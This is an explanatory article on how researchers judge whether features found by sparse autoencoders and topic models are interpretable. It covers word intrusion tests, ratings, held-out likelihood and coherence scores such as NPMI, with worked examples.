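# How to measure whether features found in neural networks are interpretable

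## Discovered features and what "interpretable" can mean

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by computing thousands or millions of intermediate numbers. Training determines what these numbers represent, but nobody records it, so interpretability research tries to work it out. Much of this research looks for features, meaning patterns or directions in a network's activity that correspond to something a person would recognise, such as Arabic script or a DNA sequence. Several methods find features without a list of things to look for. Researchers then read through the results and report that many are interpretable, a word with several different meanings. The field has no settled way of checking whether a feature is interpretable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on the internal mechanisms of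 networks, was still proposing a common framework for evaluation in November 2026.

### Topic models

People who study large collections of text met the problem earlier. A topic model is a statistical method that finds recurring themes in a set of documents. *Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (Blei, Ng and Jordan, 2003) describes the simplest kind, known as LDA, in which a topic is a probability distribution over all the words in the vocabulary and a document is a mixture of topics. Blei's *Introduction to Probabilistic Topic Models* explains the model through an imaginary procedure for writing a document. The writer first chooses the proportions of the topics, say half genetics and half data analysis. For each word, the writer then picks a topic according to those proportions and a word according to that topic's probabilities. If the genetics topic gives "gene" a probability of 0.04 and the data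 topic gives it none, about 2 per cent of the words in this document will be "gene".

To fit the model, the algorithm runs the procedure backwards, using only the documents to search for the topics and proportions that would most plausibly have produced them. Blei fitted 100 topics to 17,000 articles from *Science*. One topic's most probable words included "human", "genome", "dna" and "genetic"; another's included "computer", "models", "information" and "data". Nobody had labelled the articles, and a reader added the heading "Genetics". The name "topic model" also came later, because the distributions turned out to look like topics.

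Some of a topic model's word lists look more like topics than others. A twenty-topic model of the *Yale Law Journal* produced one list with "tax", "income", "revenue" and "treasury", and another with "argued", "early", "great", "john" and "war". The first list is clearly about tax, but it is less clear whether "john" and "war" share a theme. A measurement of interpretability should settle questions like this.

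### Neurons and sparse autoencoders

The obvious thing to inspect in a neural network is the neuron, one of the numbers that a layer computes from each input. The general term for any such number is *unit*, and a unit is active on an input when its value is above zero. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

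A common explanation for such neurons is superposition. The network represents more features than it has neurons, so each feature is a direction across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many features. This works as long as few features are present at once. Bricken and colleagues also show that mixed neurons can arise without superposition. In their example, a single neuron is either on or off, and four equally common patterns, A to D, are each followed by a different word. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's next word perfectly but has three equally likely words to choose from the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always has two equally likely words to choose from, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training to lower the loss therefore favours the neuron that responds to both patterns.

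A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to find better units than neurons. It is a small second network, trained to rebuild the first network's activations from a few active entries in a long list. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a layer of the first network yields a vector x. The SAE's encoder turns x into a list z of numbers that are never negative and mostly zero. Each entry in this list is a latent. The decoder holds one direction d for each latent and adds up the directions of the active ones:

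x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

where b is a constant offset. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

so that it trades the error of the reconstruction against a penalty on activity, at a rate that the researcher sets through λ. Some later designs drop the penalty and simply cap the number of active latents. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors, and studied one with 4,096 latents most closely. Their largest had 131,072.

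A miniature case shows what the objective does. Suppose that a layer has three neurons and the SAE has five latents, P to T, with b = 0 and λ = 0.1. Latents P, Q and R each point along one neuron: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Latent S points along (0.6, 0.8, 0) and T along (0, 0.6, 0.8). For some token the layer yields x = (3.1, 3.9, 2.0). With S at 5, R at 2 and the rest at zero, the decoder produces

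5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1) = (3, 4, 2)

The squared error is 0.02 and the penalty is 0.1 × 7 = 0.7, for a total of 0.72. Latents P, Q and R could copy x exactly, but their activity would have to add up to 9, for a penalty of 0.9. The two-latent version has the lower total despite its small error. A researcher would next collect texts on which S is active and try to say what they have in common, though the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that they have anything in common.

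### Sparse autoencoders as topic models

LDA and an SAE both reconstruct an observation as a weighted sum. LDA adds up word distributions in proportion to a document's topics, and an SAE adds up directions in proportion to the activations of its latents. Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, base a derivation on this resemblance. They adapt LDA's imaginary procedure for generating a document so that each step produces a vector instead of a word. Each step chooses a topic, takes a direction close to that topic's own, scales it by a random strength, and adds the result to a running total. The total plus some random noise is the document's embedding, a vector that summarises a whole text or image.

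They then ask which hidden strengths are the most probable, given an observed embedding D. They assume that very many tiny contributions make up each embedding, that all the contributions of one topic point the same way, and that the topics vary in strength independently of each other. Given also a uniform prior over the topic proportions and an exponential prior over the total strength, finding the most probable strengths a means minimising

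‖D − Wa‖² / 2σ² + β(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₖ)

Here the columns of W are the topic directions, σ² is the variance of the noise and β is the rate of the exponential prior. Apart from the names and the scaling, this is the SAE's objective. The squared error comes from the noise, and the sparsity penalty comes from the assumption that large total strengths are rare. A latent's activation is the document's total strength multiplied by the share that belongs to the latent's topic.

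The parallel between LDA and SAEs has limits. LDA has no counterpart to activation strength, because a word is either there or not, and a document's topic proportions must add up to one. An LDA topic is a distribution over words, but nobody can read a latent's direction, so Girrbach and Akata had to fit a word distribution to each latent afterwards, holding the SAE fixed. Their embeddings describe whole documents, while SAEs for language models usually work token by token. The independence assumption also rules out SAEs that arrange their latents in a hierarchy.

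They also infer that latents are themes in the data and that we should not expect them to work as mechanisms a researcher can steer. The derivation does not establish this, because the same sparse sum is also the formal statement of superposition, which treats the directions as parts of the network's own computation. The shared objective therefore gives no grounds for choosing between the two readings. Historically, SAEs also came from decades of work on sparse coding rather than from topic models, as Barez and colleagues note. Topic modeling now borrows from SAEs too. *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) fits LDA and two other topic models to SAE latents instead of words, because word lists are poor at expressing things like tone and style. The derivation is still a good reason to test latents with the methods researchers devised for topics.

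### Four claims in one word

Papers often call features "semantically meaningful" or "human-interpretable" without formal criteria, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out. The phrases cover at least four claims about a unit:

1. Coherence: its activating examples, the texts or images on which it is active, belong together in a reader's judgment.
2. Prediction: a short written explanation of what makes it active lets someone predict where it will be active.
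3. Sensitivity: it is active on everything that fits the explanation.
4. Use: the network learned the feature and relies on it in producing its output.

Bricken and colleagues argued such points separately. One of their latents seemed to detect Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the latent was active. That share rose from 25 per cent where the latent was barely active to 98 per cent where it was strongly active, so "Arabic script" is a good explanation of the strong activity but a doubtful one of the weak activity. The evidence for sensitivity was more mixed. In a sample of text, the latent missed five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different latent was active at exactly those places. To test whether the network used the latent, the researchers subtracted its contribution and ran the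 rest of the network. In one passage, the network's predictions of every Arabic-script token got worse. This experiment was needed because an SAE is trained only on activations, and its latents could in principle reflect structure in the text that the network does not use. The researchers also say they chose these latents because they were easy to analyse, so the case is a good example of how to test the claims but poor evidence about the typical latent.

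One of these claims about a latent can be true while the others are false, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a collection of 10,000 passages includes 200 cooking recipes, and that a latent is active on 20 of the recipes and on nothing else. Anyone who looks at a handful of its activating examples will see recipes, so coherence is perfect. But someone who uses the explanation "cooking recipes" to sort 20 randomly drawn recipes will mark all of them as activating and be right about only two on average. Suppose also that no short explanation does better, because the 20 recipes differ from the other 180 only in a complicated combination of punctuation and sentence length. Prediction then fails, and sensitivity is only 10 per cent. Finally, suppose that setting the latent to zero doesn't change the network's output, so the claim of use fails too. A similar latent might even appear in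 another SAE trained on a copy of the network with random weights, because recipes have a distinctive vocabulary whether or not a network has learned about them.

Prediction and sensitivity are both poor in this example, but an easier test would have made prediction look good. If the 20 activating recipes were mixed with 20 passages about law or football, "cooking recipes" would sort all 40 correctly, even though the latent is still inactive on nine recipes in ten. Conversely, a latent that is active on every recipe and every legal contract has perfect sensitivity to recipes, but "cooking recipes" predicts its activity badly. The wording of the explanation matters just as much. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes a real latent that is most active on the English words "living room" and inactive on the French. It may be an excellent detector of the English phrase, but it is not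 an excellent detector of references to living rooms in general.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, grades evidence according to the claim it supports. For a description of a latent, it rates a label based on selected activating examples as weak evidence, correct predictions on unseen examples as moderate, and success on near misses and counterexamples as stronger. For a claim about mechanism, it requires interventions with controls. It treats usefulness separately, since a latent can help classify texts or steer a model without being part of how the model normally works. Researchers do not always keep these claims separate. *Position* (2026), an argument about causal language in interpretability research, describes a recurring pattern in which researchers report that each feature has a single meaning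 and offer this as support for a causal claim.

### Meaning with and without words

Prediction and sensitivity both require an explanation in words. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, reject this requirement. They count a latent as interpretable if a person can grasp its meaning intuitively, and so tell activating from non-activating examples, even if nobody can put that meaning into a sentence. In their main test, the evaluator sees four texts on which a latent is active and one on which it is not, and must pick out the odd one. They did the task themselves on 56 latents, without explanations, and were right 65 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing. Lamsiyah and colleagues take the opposite view and define semantic interpretability by whether a description makes predictions that discriminate.

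The best argument for measuring interpretability without written explanations is that a poor explanation may be the fault of whoever wrote it. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports a latent that separated Italian items from others almost perfectly, scoring 0.989 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A language model explained this latent as "names of researchers and scientific authors". Scoring the latent by that explanation would have marked it down for the language model's mistake. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) makes the related point that explanations written from examples describe what the examples share, which may not be what the feature represents inside the network. Its method still produces a written explanation, but it feeds the latent's direction into a language model instead of showing it examples.

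However, the 65 per cent does not show that evaluators grasped the meanings without words. An evaluator may well have thought "recipes" before spotting the odd one out, and the experiment could not detect this. An intuition also cannot be passed to another person or used to state in advance what will activate the unit. Paulo and Belrose's definition still seems cleaner for measuring the latent itself, because it has one fewer source of error, but searching through 100,000 latents requires sentences that describe them.

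A natural language autoencoder uses text where an SAE uses latents. One copy of a language model turns an activation into a description, and a second copy turns the description back into an activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that a description may be enough to identify the activation it came from and still not explain it.

### Reliability, validity and the missing answer key

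Interpretability, in any of these senses, is what social scientists call a construct, something that researchers can't observe directly and must infer from what they can observe. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) set out the two standard questions about such a measure, whether it can be repeated (reliability) and whether it is right (validity). They illustrate poor reliability with a teacher score, computed from pupils' test results, that gave one experienced New York teacher 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. For poor validity, they describe a family of American health-care models that estimate how much care patients need from how much their care has cost. These estimates could be repeatable and still be wrong, because patients with less access to care cost less for the same illness.

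Validity is a matter of degree. Evidence for it includes scores that look plausible, cover the whole construct, agree with established measures and predict what they should. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a measure that nobody has properly validated gives a false sense of security.

The distinction between reliability and validity matters when scoring features. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran a common automatic test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. In this test, one language model writes explanations of features and another uses them to predict the features' activity. The score averaged 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004, which is very good reliability. To examine validity, Chanin used artificial activations built from known features and checked which scores rose with the SAE's true quality. Chanin could not check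 the explanation test this way, because the known features were random directions with no meaning in any language to explain. Topic modelling has had a similar problem. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, found that automatic scores favoured one topic model over others where human judgments did not.

Topic models and SAEs are attractive because they work without labels, but this also makes the validity of their results hard to check. A program that sorts photographs of cats and dogs can be checked against labels people gave the photographs, whereas there is no list of true features to compare with the output of a topic model or an SAE. Such a list may not exist. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Another SAE can't serve as the reference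 either. *Position* cites a finding that about a third of the features in a larger SAE are missing from a smaller one trained on the same data.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reconstruct activations well without finding most of the features that make them up. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) built artificial activations, each a vector of 100 numbers, from 3,200 known directions and trained four SAE designs on them. When some directions occurred much more often than others, as features in real networks do, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance in the activations. Yet three of them found only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, almost all of them among the most common, and the fourth found 43 per cent. On a real network, where the true directions are unknown, nobody could have detected these failures from the reconstruction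 alone.

Labels can provide part of the ground truth for what a latent represents. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) built pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one attribute, to check whether the latent matched to that attribute changes when the attribute does. This only works for attributes that someone thought to label. For a latent that responds to something else, the closest substitute for ground truth is still a person looking at its examples.

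## Intrusion tests for topic models

Until 2009, researchers mostly judged topic models by how well they predicted new documents. Most people can say whether a topic's word list makes sense to them, but such opinions are hard to compare across people or models. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) introduced a test with a right answer. They added a word from outside the topic to a list of its most probable words and asked people to find the added word.

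### Held-out likelihood

To measure held-out likelihood, a researcher fits the model to some of the documents and calculates how probable it makes the words in the rest. *Evaluation Methods for Topic Models* (Wallach, Murray and colleagues, 2009) gives the reasons for using this measure. Without labels, researchers cannot compute accuracy. They can check whether the topics help with another task, such as classifying documents, but they also want a measure that does not depend on a particular application. A better model should, on average, give unseen documents a higher probability.

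The researcher first estimates the new document's topic proportions θ. The probability of a word w is then its probability in each of the K topics, weighted by those proportions:

p(w) = θ₁ p(w | topic 1) + … + θₖ p(w | topic K)

For the half-genetics document described earlier, this gives the 2 per cent for "gene". The score is the average logarithm of p(w) over all the words. It is negative, and values closer to zero are better. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities. An average log likelihood of −7.32 is a perplexity of about 1,500, the same as if each word were drawn at random from 1,500 equally likely words.

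This calculation uses only the weighted sum, so models with very different topics can get the same score. Suppose every document in a collection is either three quarters genetics and one quarter data analysis, or the reverse. One model could have a separate topic for each subject. A second model could have a blended topic for each mixture and assign each document entirely to one of them. If "gene" again has a probability of 0.04 in the genetics topic, both models give it a probability of 0.03 in the first kind of document, and they agree on every other word too. But the first model has a clear genetics list and a clear data list, while both of the second model's lists mix words from the two subjects.

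Researchers looked at the topics themselves only informally. Papers printed some examples or asserted that the topics were meaningful. *In Search of Coherence and Consensus* (Morstatter and Liu, 2018) calls this "eyeballing" and points out that it can depend on one researcher's reading of the words.

### Word intrusion

The word intrusion task has four steps:

1. Pick a topic at random and take its five most probable words, say "dog", "cat", "horse", "pig" and "cow".
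2. Pick an intruder at random from the words that have a low probability in this topic but a high probability in some other topic, say "apple".
3. Shuffle the six words.
4. Ask a person to click on the word that does not belong.

Most people find "apple" easily because the other five are all animals. If the six words are "car", "teacher", "platypus", "agile", "blue" and "Zaire", they share no theme, so people tend to choose at random.

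The intruder has to be improbable in the topic under test because otherwise it might belong there, as "sheep" would among the animals. It also has to be probable in another topic so that it is unlikely to be a rare word. Most words in a large vocabulary are rare, so an intruder drawn from the whole vocabulary would often stand out for its rarity, even if the other five words had nothing in common. Some later tests control word frequency more tightly. In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) also matched the intruder's frequency in the collection to the average frequency of the topic's top words.

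Model precision is the share of people who find the intruder:

MP = (1/S) Σ 1(iₛ = ω)

Here S is the number of people, iₛ is the word that person s chose, ω is the intruder, and 1(·) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If seven of eight people choose "apple", model precision is 7/8, or 0.875. Guessing gives 1/6, or about 0.17, on average.

A score from eight people is coarse. If all eight guess independently, about 3 per cent of meaningless topics will score 0.5 or more by luck. Real guesses are not independent. Morstatter and Liu built control topics from words drawn at random from research grant abstracts. One consisted of "maps", "resource", "visual", "manifestation" and "seem", with "can" as the intruder. People's choices clustered on "can" and "seem", so this random topic scored about as well as a typical topic that the researchers had put together by hand.

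Low scores can mislead too. One topic that Chang and colleagues found in *New York Times* articles had the top words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight people chose "taxis" as the intruder. "Taxis" was one of the topic's own words, so model precision was at most 0.125, which is worse than guessing. But these people could probably have named the theme of the other four words. Model precision ignores which wrong answers people gave, so it doesn't distinguish this topic from one with no theme.

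### Topic intrusion

A topic model also estimates which topics each document contains, and those estimates can be wrong even if every topic is clear. Topic intrusion tests them:

1. Show a person the title and the first few sentences of a document.
2. Show four topics, each as a list of its eight most probable words. Three are the topics with the largest proportions in the document. The fourth, the intruder, comes at random from the topics with low proportions.
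3. Ask the person to click on the topic that does not belong with the document.

People see less of the document than the model used. Chang and colleagues accepted this to save time, and chose newspaper and encyclopedia articles partly because their opening sentences usually summarise the rest.

The score, topic log odds, compares the proportion θ* that the model gave the true intruder with the proportion θₛ that it gave the topic person s chose:

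TLO = (1/S) Σ (log θ* − log θₛ)

Chang and colleagues illustrate this with an intruder whose proportion is 0.05. Someone who finds it scores log(0.05/0.05), which is 0, the best possible result. Someone who rejects a topic with a proportion of 0.15 scores log(0.05/0.15), or about −1.1, and rejecting one with a proportion of 0.5 scores about −2.3. If five of eight people find the intruder, two reject the 0.15 topic and one rejects the 0.5 topic, the document's topic log odds is (0 − 2.2 − 2.3)/8, or about −0.56.

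The measure thus penalises people more heavily for rejecting a topic to which the model gives a high proportion. The score also depends on how extreme the model's proportions are. If the intruder's proportion were 0.001 instead of 0.05, rejecting the topic with proportion 0.5 would score −6.2 instead of −2.3 for the same choice. This makes it risky to compare topic log odds between models that spread their proportions differently.

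In a 50-topic model of Wikipedia, the article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, scored close to zero because it is about one specific thing. The article "Book", which touches on history, science and commerce, scored near the bottom, and people's choices did not match the model's proportions. Social scientists who use topics as measurements depend on these assignments, and Ying, Montgomery and Stewart (2021) extended the crowdsourced approach for that purpose in *Topics, Concepts, and Measurement*.

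### What the 2009 experiment found

Chang and colleagues compared three topic models, which differ in their assumptions about a document's topic proportions. Probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI) assumes nothing about them and fits each document's proportions separately. LDA assumes they come from a distribution in which the topics are nearly independent. The correlated topic model (CTM) allows for topics that tend to occur together, as genetics and medicine might.

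The researchers fitted each of the three models with 50, 100 and 150 topics to two collections, 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, for a total of 18 fitted models. They tested 50 topics and 100 documents from each fitted model, and eight people did each task, which comes to 7,200 answers on word intrusion and 14,400 on topic intrusion. The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and earned between 7 and 15 cents for every ten tasks.

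For comparison, the researchers held out a fifth of the documents and computed the average log likelihood per word:

| Collection and number of topics | LDA | CTM | pLSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*, 50 | −7.3214 | −7.3335 | −7.3384 |
| *New York Times*, 100 | −7.2761 | −7.2647 | −7.2834 |
| *New York Times*, 150 | −7.2477 | −7.2467 | −7.2382 |
| Wikipedia, 50 | −7.5257 | −7.5332 | −7.5378 |
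| Wikipedia, 100 | −7.4629 | −7.4385 | −7.4748 |
| Wikipedia, 150 | −7.4266 | −7.3872 | −7.4355 |

Likelihood improved with the number of topics in every case, and CTM had the best likelihood in three of six comparisons. On a second measure of prediction, the average rank a model gave to the words that actually appeared, CTM was best in five of the six. The differences between models were small. With 150 topics on Wikipedia, CTM gave the words in new documents probabilities about 4 per cent higher than LDA did.

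People's answers ranked the models differently. Average model precision was mostly between about 0.65 and 0.8, far above guessing, so typical topics from all three models meant something to people. LDA usually did best, at roughly 0.8 by Hoyle and colleagues' later reading of the results, while CTM did worst despite its better predictions. pLSI's precision fell as the number of topics grew. LDA and pLSI also generally beat CTM on topic intrusion. Models that predicted better, as measured by likelihood, tended to have lower model precision, meaning that people found their topics less coherent.

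The experiment clearly shows that better likelihood does not guarantee more meaningful topics. The evidence that improving likelihood makes topics worse is weaker, because each trend line covers one type of model on one collection and has only three points, for 50, 100 and 150 topics. Also, only eight people judged each topic, and Hoyle and colleagues later calculated that such comparisons need at least fifteen.

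The test itself may also partly explain CTM's low scores. Because CTM finds topics that go together, the intruder for one topic may come from a closely related one, which makes it harder to spot. Chang and colleagues suggest this explanation, and a later result makes it more plausible. Morstatter and Liu built control topics by hand from words typical of a single field, such as the social sciences and humanities. They expected these topics to be easy, but people did better on ordinary LDA topics, probably because the intruders in the hand-made topics came from the same field as the other words.

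To measure how much this matters, Prouteau and colleagues fitted six kinds of topic model to articles on the philosophy of science and gave five annotators 330 word intrusion tasks. Fewer annotators found the intruder when it was closer in meaning to the topic's words, but the correlation was weak (−0.145). Correcting for this similarity did not change the models' ranking. They did not test CTM, so the effect could still be larger for that model.

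### Rating topics on a three-point scale

A simpler alternative is to ask people directly how good a topic is. In *Automatic Evaluation of Topic Coherence*, Newman, Lau and colleagues (2010) had nine people rate 237 topics on a scale from 1 ("useless") to 3 ("useful"). The topics came from news articles and books, and each was shown as its ten most probable words. Raters were asked to consider whether the topic was meaningful, whether it resembled a subject heading, and whether they could easily give it a short label. They were also advised to imagine using the topic to search for documents on a subject.

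All nine raters gave a 3 to the topic beginning "space", "earth", "moon", "science" and "scientist", and a 1 to the one beginning "dog", "moment", "hand", "face" and "love". The average rank correlation between one rater and the rest was 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the collection and how the researchers combined the other raters' scores. Newman and colleagues add that the useless topics were stable statistical patterns in the texts rather than accidents of the fitting procedure, which means that a pattern can be real without being interpretable.

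The two tasks usually give similar results. According to *An Automatic Approach for Document-level Topic Model Evaluation* (2017), Lau and colleagues found a strong correlation between them in 2014. Stray words affect them differently, however. Hoyle and colleagues told their raters that a list of nine words about art plus "fossils" should still count as "very related". By that standard, the topic with "taxis" might get a good rating, although it failed word intrusion almost completely. The rating is arguably the fairer measure of such a topic for someone who wants to browse a collection by subject.

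Ratings have a different weakness because people are good at finding meaning. Morstatter and Liu acknowledge that a person may always be able to assign some meaning to a group of words. Someone who sees "dog", "moment", "hand", "face" and "love" could decide the topic is sentimental novels and give it a 3, and nothing in the task would show that this was a mistake. Newman's raters did not do this, but they had detailed guidelines and examples of useless topics.

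In word intrusion, the intruder is chosen before the person sees the six words. A story that connects all six does not help the person find it, and a story invented to connect five will probably leave out the wrong word. People who invent a meaning will therefore be right about one time in six, unless the intruder stands out in some other way. Ratings have no such known baseline, so researchers have to add bad topics to see how people rate them. Hoyle and colleagues mixed sixteen deliberately poor topics into their survey.

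In word intrusion, the model determines which answer counts as correct. The seven people who chose "taxis" were wrong only in that they disagreed with the model, and the test is meant to detect that disagreement.

### Loose and overlapping topics

People can spot an obvious intruder even when the topic's own words don't all fit together well. Morstatter and Liu compare two topics from news articles. One has "trading", "market", "exchange", "stock" and "nyse", with "cosmonaut" as the intruder. The other has "language", "english", "word", "greek" and "century", with "drew" as the intruder. People can find both intruders, so model precision does not show that "century" fits its topic less well than "nyse" does.

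One variant of the test asks people to pick two intruders, although the list contains only one. In a tight topic, people should find the real intruder but disagree about the second, while in a loose topic their second choices should converge. The score is the entropy of the choices among the topic's own five words, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of those choices that went to each word. Suppose eight people each choose one of the five words. If their choices split 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1, the entropy is 2.25 bits, close to the maximum of 2.32. If seven of them choose the same word, it is 0.54 bits. Random topics also score high, because they have no obvious second choice, so the measure is only meaningful alongside model precision.

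Word intrusion also examines each topic separately, so a model could score well even if several of its coherent topics are nearly the same. Prouteau and colleagues designed topic word mixing to detect this. Annotators see eight words, either the top eight from one topic or the top four from each of two similar topics, and say whether they come from one topic or two. Top2Vec, a method that finds topics by clustering documents, came last of the six on word intrusion, with an accuracy of 0.69, but first on topic word mixing. However, topic word mixing is less reliable. Agreement between annotators was 0.27, compared with 0.69 for word intrusion, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

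### What readers need to know

People can only recognise a theme they know something about. Mayhew (2013), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, a set of slides about the 2009 study, gives the example of a curling topic with the words "broom", "ice", "Canada", "rock", "sheet" and "stone". All six relate to the sport, but a reader who has never watched it might take "Canada" or "broom" for the intruder. Mayhew objects that topics score better on word intrusion when their words are similar to each other, like the names of animals, than when their words relate to the same subject in different ways.

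In early trials, Chang and colleagues found that the task demanded too much encyclopedic knowledge, so they removed all proper nouns from both collections before fitting the models. This made the test fairer to the participants, but the results do not cover topics that depend on names, such as those of the people and places in a particular war. Prouteau and colleagues instead recruited philosophy students with training in the philosophy of science, which is harder to do on a large scale.

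For each question, Hoyle and colleagues asked people whether they knew the words. This helps to distinguish an incoherent topic from an unfamiliar one, but people can know all the words and still miss the connection. One topic from the *New York Times* included "condolences", "mourns", "heartfelt", "esteemed" and "board_of_directors". These words all go together in the newspaper's obituaries. People gave the topic an average rating of 2.6 out of 3, but only 23 per cent found the intruder.

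## Automatic coherence scores for topics

Word intrusion needs several people to judge each topic, which is impractical for a researcher who wants to compare hundreds of versions of a topic model. Researchers therefore looked for a score that a computer could calculate from a topic's word list and that would agree with people's judgments. The resulting scores agreed well with people on the topic models of the time. Researchers then used them to choose between newer kinds of model without checking that the agreement still held. A group checked in 2021 and found much weaker agreement.

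### Scoring pairs of words

Words that belong to the same subject tend to appear near each other in ordinary text. In 2010 Newman and colleagues, who had people rate topics on a three-point scale, used this fact to predict the ratings. Their method moves a short window along a large collection of text, called the reference corpus. It records the share of windows that contain each word, and the share that contain both words of a pair. The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of words a and b compares how often they appear together with how often they would do so if they were independent:

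PMI(a, b) = ln [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

PMI is zero for independent words and positive for words that appear together more often than that. It has no fixed upper limit. Normalised PMI (NPMI) divides it by the largest value it could have, given how often the two words appear together:

NPMI(a, b) = PMI(a, b) / −ln p(a, b)

NPMI runs from −1 to 1, and two words that only appear together get a 1. A topic's score is usually the average NPMI over all pairs of its top words, which is 45 pairs for ten words.

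Suppose "album" and "band" each appear in 1 per cent of windows and appear together in 0.2 per cent. That is 20 times as often as expected by chance, so their PMI is ln 20, or about 3.00, and their NPMI is 3.00/6.21, or about 0.48. Now suppose "basidia" and "hyphae", two terms from the study of fungi, each appear in one window in 10,000 and appear together in one in 20,000. That is 5,000 times as often as expected by chance, so their PMI is about 8.52 and their NPMI is 8.52/9.90, or about 0.86.

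Part of the fungus words' higher score is justified, because half of the windows with "basidia" also contain "hyphae", while only a fifth of those with "album" contain "band". But if the share were a fifth for the fungus words too, their NPMI would still be about 0.70, compared with 0.48 for "album" and "band". That difference comes entirely from the fungus words being rarer. Normalising reduces PMI's bias towards rare words but doesn't remove it.

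C_v, a score from 2015, is also popular. It represents each top word by a list of its NPMI values with all the top words, including itself, usually counted in windows of 110 words. It adds these lists together and takes the cosine of the angle between each list and the total, which is higher when the two point in more similar directions. The topic's score is the average cosine. Two words can therefore raise the score without appearing together, as long as they appear with the same other words. Suppose a topic has only three words, where "hospital" has an NPMI of 0.5 with both "nurse" and "doctor", and "nurse" and "doctor" have an NPMI of 0 with each other. The average NPMI of the pairs is 0.33, but C_v is 0.84.

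A C_v score is also hard to interpret on its own, because unrelated words do not score zero. Each word has an NPMI of 1 with itself, so ten words with no association would score 1/√10, or about 0.32.

### Agreement with people in 2014

In *Machine Reading Tea Leaves*, Lau, Newman and Baldwin (2014) collected about eight ratings for each topic in the 18 fitted models from the 2009 word intrusion experiment. They then correlated the automatic scores with the ratings in two ways. For whole models, they averaged the scores of each model's topics and compared the nine models from each collection. For single topics, they compared the roughly 900 topics from each collection. The table gives their results when the reference corpus came from the same source as the topics.

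| Correlation with average ratings | Whole models, Wikipedia | Whole models, news | Single topics, Wikipedia | Single topics, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMI | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| NPMI | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| One person's ratings | – | – | 0.62 | 0.63 |

On single topics, NPMI predicted the average rating at least as well as one person's rating did. On whole models, the correlation was close to perfect, which justified using NPMI to compare models. But each collection had only nine models, so a correlation of 0.90 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about 0.6 and 0.98. The nine models were also similar to each other, since they came from only three methods.

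The poor result for PMI on Wikipedia shows the effect of rare words. People gave a perfect 3 to two topics, one with "electron", "laser", "magnetic", "voltage" and "wavelength", and the other with "city", "county", "district", "population" and "town". With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, both topics scored 0.52 on NPMI, but the first scored 0.54 on PMI and the second only 0.34. "City" appears about 70 times as often in Wikipedia as "electron" does.

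Lau and colleagues also automated word intrusion. Their program computed how strongly each of the six words was associated with the other five, and a classifier learned to pick out the intruder from these numbers. This required no hand-labeled data, because a computer can generate as many intruders as needed. For whole models, the program's success rates correlated with people's at 0.91 or more when it used PMI. For single topics, the correlation was 0.55 on Wikipedia and 0.60 on news, compared with about 0.75 between two groups of people.

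The two human tests also agreed less on single topics, where their correlation was only about 0.65, than on whole models, where it was at least 0.90. One topic consisted of "choice", "count", "give", "i.e." and "simply". People rated it near the bottom of the scale, yet everyone found the intruder, "unionist", because it was so unlike the other words. Averaging over many topics evens out such cases, so a score can be good enough for comparing models even if it is unreliable for any one topic.

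All these scores depend on the reference corpus. Lau and colleagues usually got the best results for whole models when the corpus matched the topics, although for single Wikipedia topics NPMI did slightly better with news as the reference. Hoyle and colleagues later found, however, that Wikipedia counts agreed best with human judgments even for topics from the *New York Times*.

### Forty papers without a human test

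After 2014, NPMI became the standard way to compare topic models. Many of the new models were neural topic models, which use a neural network to learn topics. Hoyle and colleagues examined forty papers that introduced such models. All forty papers claimed more coherent topics than earlier models produced, but none included human judgments of coherence.

The automatic scores in these papers were also hard to compare. Three quarters of the papers did not clearly name the reference corpus. Some counted two words as appearing together if they occurred anywhere in the same document, a version of NPMI that nobody had checked against human judgments. Only 13 per cent of the papers had tuned all the models they compared, and 28 per cent reported several runs or a significance test.

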